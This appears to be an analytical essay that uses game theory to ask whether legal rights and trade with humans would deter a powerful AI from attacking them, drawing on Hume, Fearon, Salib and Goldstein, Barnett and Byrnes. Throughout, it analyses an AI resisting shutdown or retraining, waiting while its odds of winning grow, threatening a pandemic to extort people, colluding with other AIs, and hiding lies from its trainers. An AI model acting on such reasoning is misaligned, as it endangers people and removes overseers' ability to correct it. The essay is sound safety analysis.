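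Hume imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thinks we should treat them gently out of humanity but would owe them no justice. They could not really own anything: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". As Annette Baier explains in *Hume on Resentment*, the equality that matters is in the ability to make others feel one's resentment. So creatures much less clever than us could still have a claim to justice if they could hurt us enough.

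Hume gives three examples. Animals really are in this position. Europeans imagined that the native peoples of America were too, and threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". Men in many countries are strong enough, when united, to keep women without property, but women usually win some of them over by charm. Weak groups can therefore sometimes find allies among the strong. But an agent without prosocial motives would not respond to charm or feel the compassion that alone protects Hume's helpless creatures.

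### Why patience may not help

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, patience makes cheating less attractive because the gain comes once and the losses continue. When an agent seizes everything, the gain continues too. Suppose that peace gives an agent 3 points a round for ever. If it attacks and wins, it gets 10 a round for ever, and if it attacks and loses, it gets nothing. With a chance of success p, the two options are worth

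peace: 3/(1 − δ)

attack: 10p/(1 − δ).

Since both amounts have the same divisor, attacking is better whenever p is above 0.3, whatever the discount factor. If p is 0.5, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can expect 30 points from cooperating and 50 from attacking. With a discount factor of 0.99, it can expect 300 and 500.

Patience can even make an attack more tempting. Suppose the agent also loses 20 points at the start of an attack, perhaps on weapons. At δ = 0.9, it needs a better than 50% chance of winning for the attack to be worthwhile. At δ = 0.99, it needs only 32%, because a one-time loss matters less when the gains will last longer.

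A patient agent may also wait for better odds. Suppose its chance of winning is 40% now and will be 80% in ten rounds. At δ = 0.9, attacking now is worth 40 points, ten rounds of peace followed by an attack are worth about 47, and permanent peace is worth only 30. An agent with δ below about 0.85 would do better to attack now. The patient agent instead keeps the peace for ten rounds, and during that time its partner cannot tell it from an agent that will never attack.

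These calculations assume that the agent cares only about its average result. An agent that especially feared losing everything would need better odds before choosing to fight. The calculations also treat the 3 points from peace as fixed, although the weaker side could offer more.

### Why rational rivals should prefer a deal

An attack with a 50% chance of success is worth 5 points a round on average. If the weaker side had 2 points to spare, it could prevent the attack by raising the stronger side's share from 3 to 5. Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* that, under very broad conditions, rational states should have some deal that both prefer to fighting, because war is costly and risky.

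For example, suppose two sides dispute 100 units of wealth and a war would destroy 20 of them:

| One side's chance of winning | What it can expect from war | What the other side can expect | Its share in deals that both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 80% | 64 | 16 | 64 to 84 |
| 95% | 76 | 4 | 76 to 96 |
| 99% | 79 | 1 | 79 to 99 |

Every row leaves room for a deal, because a deal saves the 20 units that war would destroy. But the least the weaker side would accept falls from 40 units to 1. The room for a deal can also shrink if war would destroy less. With a 99% chance of winning and only 1 unit lost to war, the stronger side would accept no less than 98 units.

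*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* summarizes Fearon's two main explanations for why wars happen. States have private information about their strength and resolve, and a reason to bluff about it. They may also be unable to commit to keeping a deal. Fearon found a third explanation less convincing, that states cannot divide what they are fighting over. Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that such cases are really commitment problems.

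Commitment is especially difficult when power is shifting. Suppose that two sides dispute an income of 100 units a round, and war would permanently destroy a fifth of it. One side has an 80% chance of winning a war today, but will have only a 30% chance from the next round on. By fighting today, this declining side can expect 64 units a round. If it waits, the rising side could give it all 100 units today, but would later have no reason to give it more than 24, which is what it could then expect from a war. At δ = 0.9, fighting now is worth 640 units to the declining side, and waiting is worth at most 316.

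If the rising side kept a promise to give the declining side 70 units a round for ever, both would do better than by fighting. The declining side would get 70 units instead of 64, and the rising side 30 instead of 16. But the rising side would gain by breaking the promise once it was stronger, and the declining side can foresee this. Fearon therefore attributes preventive wars to the lack of a binding promise rather than to the shift in power itself. Patience also makes this problem worse. With a δ below about 0.47, the declining side would take the 100 units today and keep the peace.

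*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this to states racing to build artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A state that expects a rival to build it first may prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning. Humans could face the same choice with an AI whose power is growing.

### A game between humans and AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model such a conflict and propose a legal remedy. They are interested in AIs that can plan strategically, have goals that conflict with ours and are moderately powerful. A moderately powerful AI has some chance of escaping human control, but cannot be sure of defeating humanity. For simplicity, they treat humans and AIs as two players:

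| | Other side attacks | Other side ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. An "attack" by humans includes switching the AI off, retraining it to have other goals or controlling it completely. An attack by the AI is anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals.

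Salib and Goldstein think current law makes it the default for humans and AIs to attack each other. An AI is its developer's property, and the developer has reason to replace an AI that shares 40% of the developer's goals with one that shares 80%. Police and courts would take the developer's side. An AI that foresees this has reason to resist, and killing or bribing one executive would not make it safe. Each side therefore has reason to disable the other permanently before it can strike back.

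Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, they argue, because it already expects humans to switch it off. They also doubt that giving the AI a right not to be deleted would be enough. With that right, humans might get 3,500 points from exploiting the AI, and the AI might get 1,500. The AI would then prefer obeying to a mutual attack worth 1,000, and humans would prefer exploiting it to ignoring it.

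But this solution is fragile. If a one-sided attack earned 3,999 points instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AI the 1,000 it needed without falling below the 3,000 they would get by ignoring it. Humans would also gain by taking the right away later, and the AI would know this, so the commitment problem applies to humans too, at least while they are the stronger side.

### Many small trades

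Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. In their example of a sale, the buyer could take the goods without paying, and the seller could take the money without delivering. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both keep the bargain and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0. If a court makes the cheat compensate the victim, each gets 2 instead, so neither gains by cheating.

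A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to attack each other would be useless, because the loser might have no court left to sue in. But courts could enforce ordinary deals, such as trading a vaccine for computing time. If each side earns 3 points per deal, each has 5,001 points after 1,667 deals, which is more than a successful attack would bring. Neither side then has to rely on the other's goodwill, because each would lose by ending the trade.

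Evidence from human conflicts gives some support to the idea that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have had less religious violence. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But both sides in these conflicts were human and each could hurt the other, so we can learn little from these cases about an agent that could win easily and did not care about its trading partners.

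### Problems with the model

With enough discounting, no number of trades is sufficient. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But an endless series of trades worth 3 points each has a present value of 3/(1 − δ), which is above 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.99, the series is worth only 300. Their argument can still hold if trades are frequent, because δ here is the weight on each trade relative to the one before. If the two sides made a thousand trades a day, a daily δ of about 0.55 would be enough.

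A more serious problem is that the winner of a war gets 5,000 points only once, while the gains from trade continue forever. In reality, power stations and computers would keep producing after an AI had seized them. If the AI could expect more per round from seizing them than from keeping its own resources and trading, no number of rounds would make trade the better choice. Salib and Goldstein are right that war would destroy the gains from trade, but trade is better for the AI only if those gains are larger than the lasting gains from conquest.

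Their model also assumes that an attacker loses its earlier earnings from trade. In a three-round version, each trade is worth 4 points and an attack 10, so three trades earn more than an attack. But if the attacker kept those earnings, it could trade twice and then attack, for a total of 18. They say that cooperation requires a game with no fixed number of rounds. Even then, an agent whose chance of winning was growing could have reason to trade now and attack later.

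They do recognize that mutual attack remains an equilibrium even if trade is very valuable. If one side expects an attack, its best reply is to attack too. How much doubt trade can survive depends on how much it is worth:

| Total value of trade to each side | Trade is better if the chance that the other side attacks is below |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 83% |

Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting the rights early, before AIs are dangerous. Humans would give up some income they could have taken by force, which would be a credible sign that they meant to cooperate.

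Their most important concession is that granting AIs rights could delay a war and make it worse. A moderately powerful AI might save its earnings, buy more computing power and eventually become strong enough to attack with little risk. By then, humans would have lost the chance they once had of defeating it. In their model, denying rights is still more dangerous, because an AI without rights already has reason to attack. The case for taking the risk is weaker if humans could control the AI for several more years without granting it rights.

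To reduce the danger, Salib and Goldstein would not let AIs copy themselves freely or improve their own abilities without human oversight. They also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI attacked, since humans could live without those chips more easily than the AI could. The system would not have to work every time, because even a moderate chance of losing the chips would make an attack less attractive. This would help preserve the rough equality that Hobbes relied on, in which the weak can still do serious damage.

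### What could humans still sell?

Trade prevents conflict only while humans have something to offer. Humans would own land and machines at first, but an AI could eventually buy whatever it wanted. After that, Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on humans having labor to trade.

An AI might have reason to hire humans even if it could do every job better. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Doing the return herself would cost Alice $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty even though Betty is slower. Economists say that Betty has a comparative advantage in tax returns, because she gives up less by doing them.

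An AI that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible might pay people to maintain its computers, so that it could spend all its computing time on primes. The better it became at finding primes, the more primes it would miss by doing other work.

This works only if the AI's scarcest resource is something humans don't need much of. People can live without AI chips, so an AI that was short of chips might pay them in food or medicine. But people need energy, so an AI that was short of energy, and could do the maintenance with less of it than people use, would do better to take the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark", as Salib and Goldstein put it. They hope that a very powerful AI would remove this conflict by inventing new sources of energy.

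Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee anyone a living wage. Suppose a day of maintenance work by a human saves the AI computing time worth 10 points to it. The AI will offer a worker up to 10 points for that work. But if it could produce 12 points with the land and energy that keep the worker alive, it would rather have the land and energy. Cheaper robots could also reduce the value of a day's maintenance from 10 points to 1.

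Alice hires Betty partly because she cannot take Betty's office or force her to work for nothing. The theory of comparative advantage shows that both can do better by trading than by not trading, but it does not show that trading is better than robbery for someone strong enough to rob. Even if Hume's helpless creatures had been excellent workers, we would have had no selfish reason to give them more than it took to keep them working.

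### Trade or extortion?

*Consider granting AIs freedom* argues for giving AIs legal rights, and in it Barnett imagines an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If its abilities were roughly human, theft or violence would probably get it locked up or switched off, and then it could make no paperclips. If it could own property, it would get more paperclips by earning money and buying them.

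Byrnes replied that the same AI might make even more paperclips by both owning property and secretly breaking the law. He compared giving it property so that it need not deceive us to giving burglars our money so that they need not pick our locks. In one of his examples, an AI could double its wealth by causing a pandemic that killed the humans it had to work with, but had a 40% chance of being caught. Even if it lost everything when caught, it would on average end up with 1.2 times its present wealth. Barnett answered that, at least in the near future, a pandemic would also damage the economy and the survivors would retaliate.

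Barnett also cited Fearon to argue that rational agents with different values can usually find a deal they both prefer to conflict. Byrnes accepted that such a deal might exist, but thought it could amount to extortion. For example, an AI might offer not to release a pandemic if humans doubled its wealth. Both sides would prefer this deal to a pandemic, but the AI, or another one, could repeat the threat five minutes later and demand far more.

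Byrnes thinks the deal would also get worse for humans as AIs grew stronger, because war would harm the AIs less and humans would have less to offer. Eventually the "negotiated solution" might be that humans could die painlessly if they did not resist. This is an extreme version of the division of 100 units above, where a deal always exists but the smallest share the weaker side would accept falls almost to nothing.

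Barnett replied that as humans became easier to kill, there would also be less reason to kill them. Hunter-gatherers control very little of the modern world, so hardly anyone has a reason to attack them. He thinks humans could similarly retire comfortably in a much richer economy, even if AIs sometimes extorted money from them.

The hunter-gatherer comparison is less reassuring if the weak have something the strong want, as Hume's example of the native Americans shows. Barnett is probably right that supporting humanity would take only a small part of a vast AI economy. A slightly kind AI might willingly give up that much, but a purely selfish one would do so only if it would lose even more by taking the humans' share.

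Barnett also argues, without assuming kindness, that today's strongest AIs might support a norm against harming weaker agents because they may become weak compared with later AIs. The norm could work if each generation expected the next to punish anyone who had broken it. But the next generation would need its own reason to punish violators, and an AI that expected to stay the strongest would have nothing to gain from the norm.

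If there were several independent AIs, humans might be able to ally with some against the others. Byrnes doubts that this would protect humans for long, because the AIs could all gain by agreeing to take everything humans own, and he expects very capable agents to be able to organize this. But they would then have to divide the proceeds, and the weakest AI might worry that the others would turn on it next. That gives it some reason to defend humans' property, unless the AIs are copies with the same goal, as Byrnes thinks they may well be.

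### Would a superintelligence care about us?

If an agent is certain to win and doesn't need us, only its own motives can hold it back. Suppose it gives a weight w to our interests and 1 − w to its own. Seizing everything would raise its income from 3 points a round to 10. If we lost 7 points a round as a result, w would have to be at least 0.5 to stop it. But we might lose far more than the agent gained. If we lost 63 points a round, a weight of 0.1 would be enough, so a fairly small amount of concern for us could restrain an agent that patience and trade could not.

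Byrnes does not expect AI to have even that much unless researchers find a way to put it there. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), he argues that random actions would never build a company or create a new science, so an AI that can do these things must have some way of finding the right actions. He thinks only two ways work in practice.

An AI can imitate people, or it can search for whatever actions achieve its goals. Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, and that this is why they are not ruthless by default. Programs trained by reinforcement learning search instead, and they use any means that work unless their designers prevent it. If the designers penalize lying, for example, the AI may learn to avoid getting caught. Evolution gave humans social instincts that restrain them, but Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to give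 an AI something similar.

He argues that imitation alone cannot produce a superintelligence, because it cannot take an AI far beyond what people already know. Developers will therefore have to rely on the search for results, whether they improve language models or replace them. He expects either path to produce a "ruthless sociopath" by default.

A commenter objected that developers already use more and more reinforcement learning on language models. A model that starts by imitating people might keep roughly human goals as it gets better at achieving them. Humans also invent things by searching for what works, and most are not ruthless. If a model has picked up something like our social instincts from our writing, those instincts might continue to guide it.

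In reply, Byrnes imagined sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. He thinks that to make scientific progress there, they would have to choose which new ideas to keep based on what worked, or errors would pile up. Over time, what they learned this way would outweigh what they had learned from people. The commenter was not persuaded that this had to happen, but agreed that developers might well produce a ruthless AI by accident.

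Experiments on existing models give some support to each view. Piche and colleagues trained language models, each on its own reward, and the models began by cooperating but drifted into defection, much as Byrnes would predict. But Claude Opus 4.6, which has also had a good deal of training beyond imitation, often cooperated in a last round where cooperating could only reduce its own payoff. Neither experiment involved a model that could have taken everything from its partner, so neither shows how such a model would behave.
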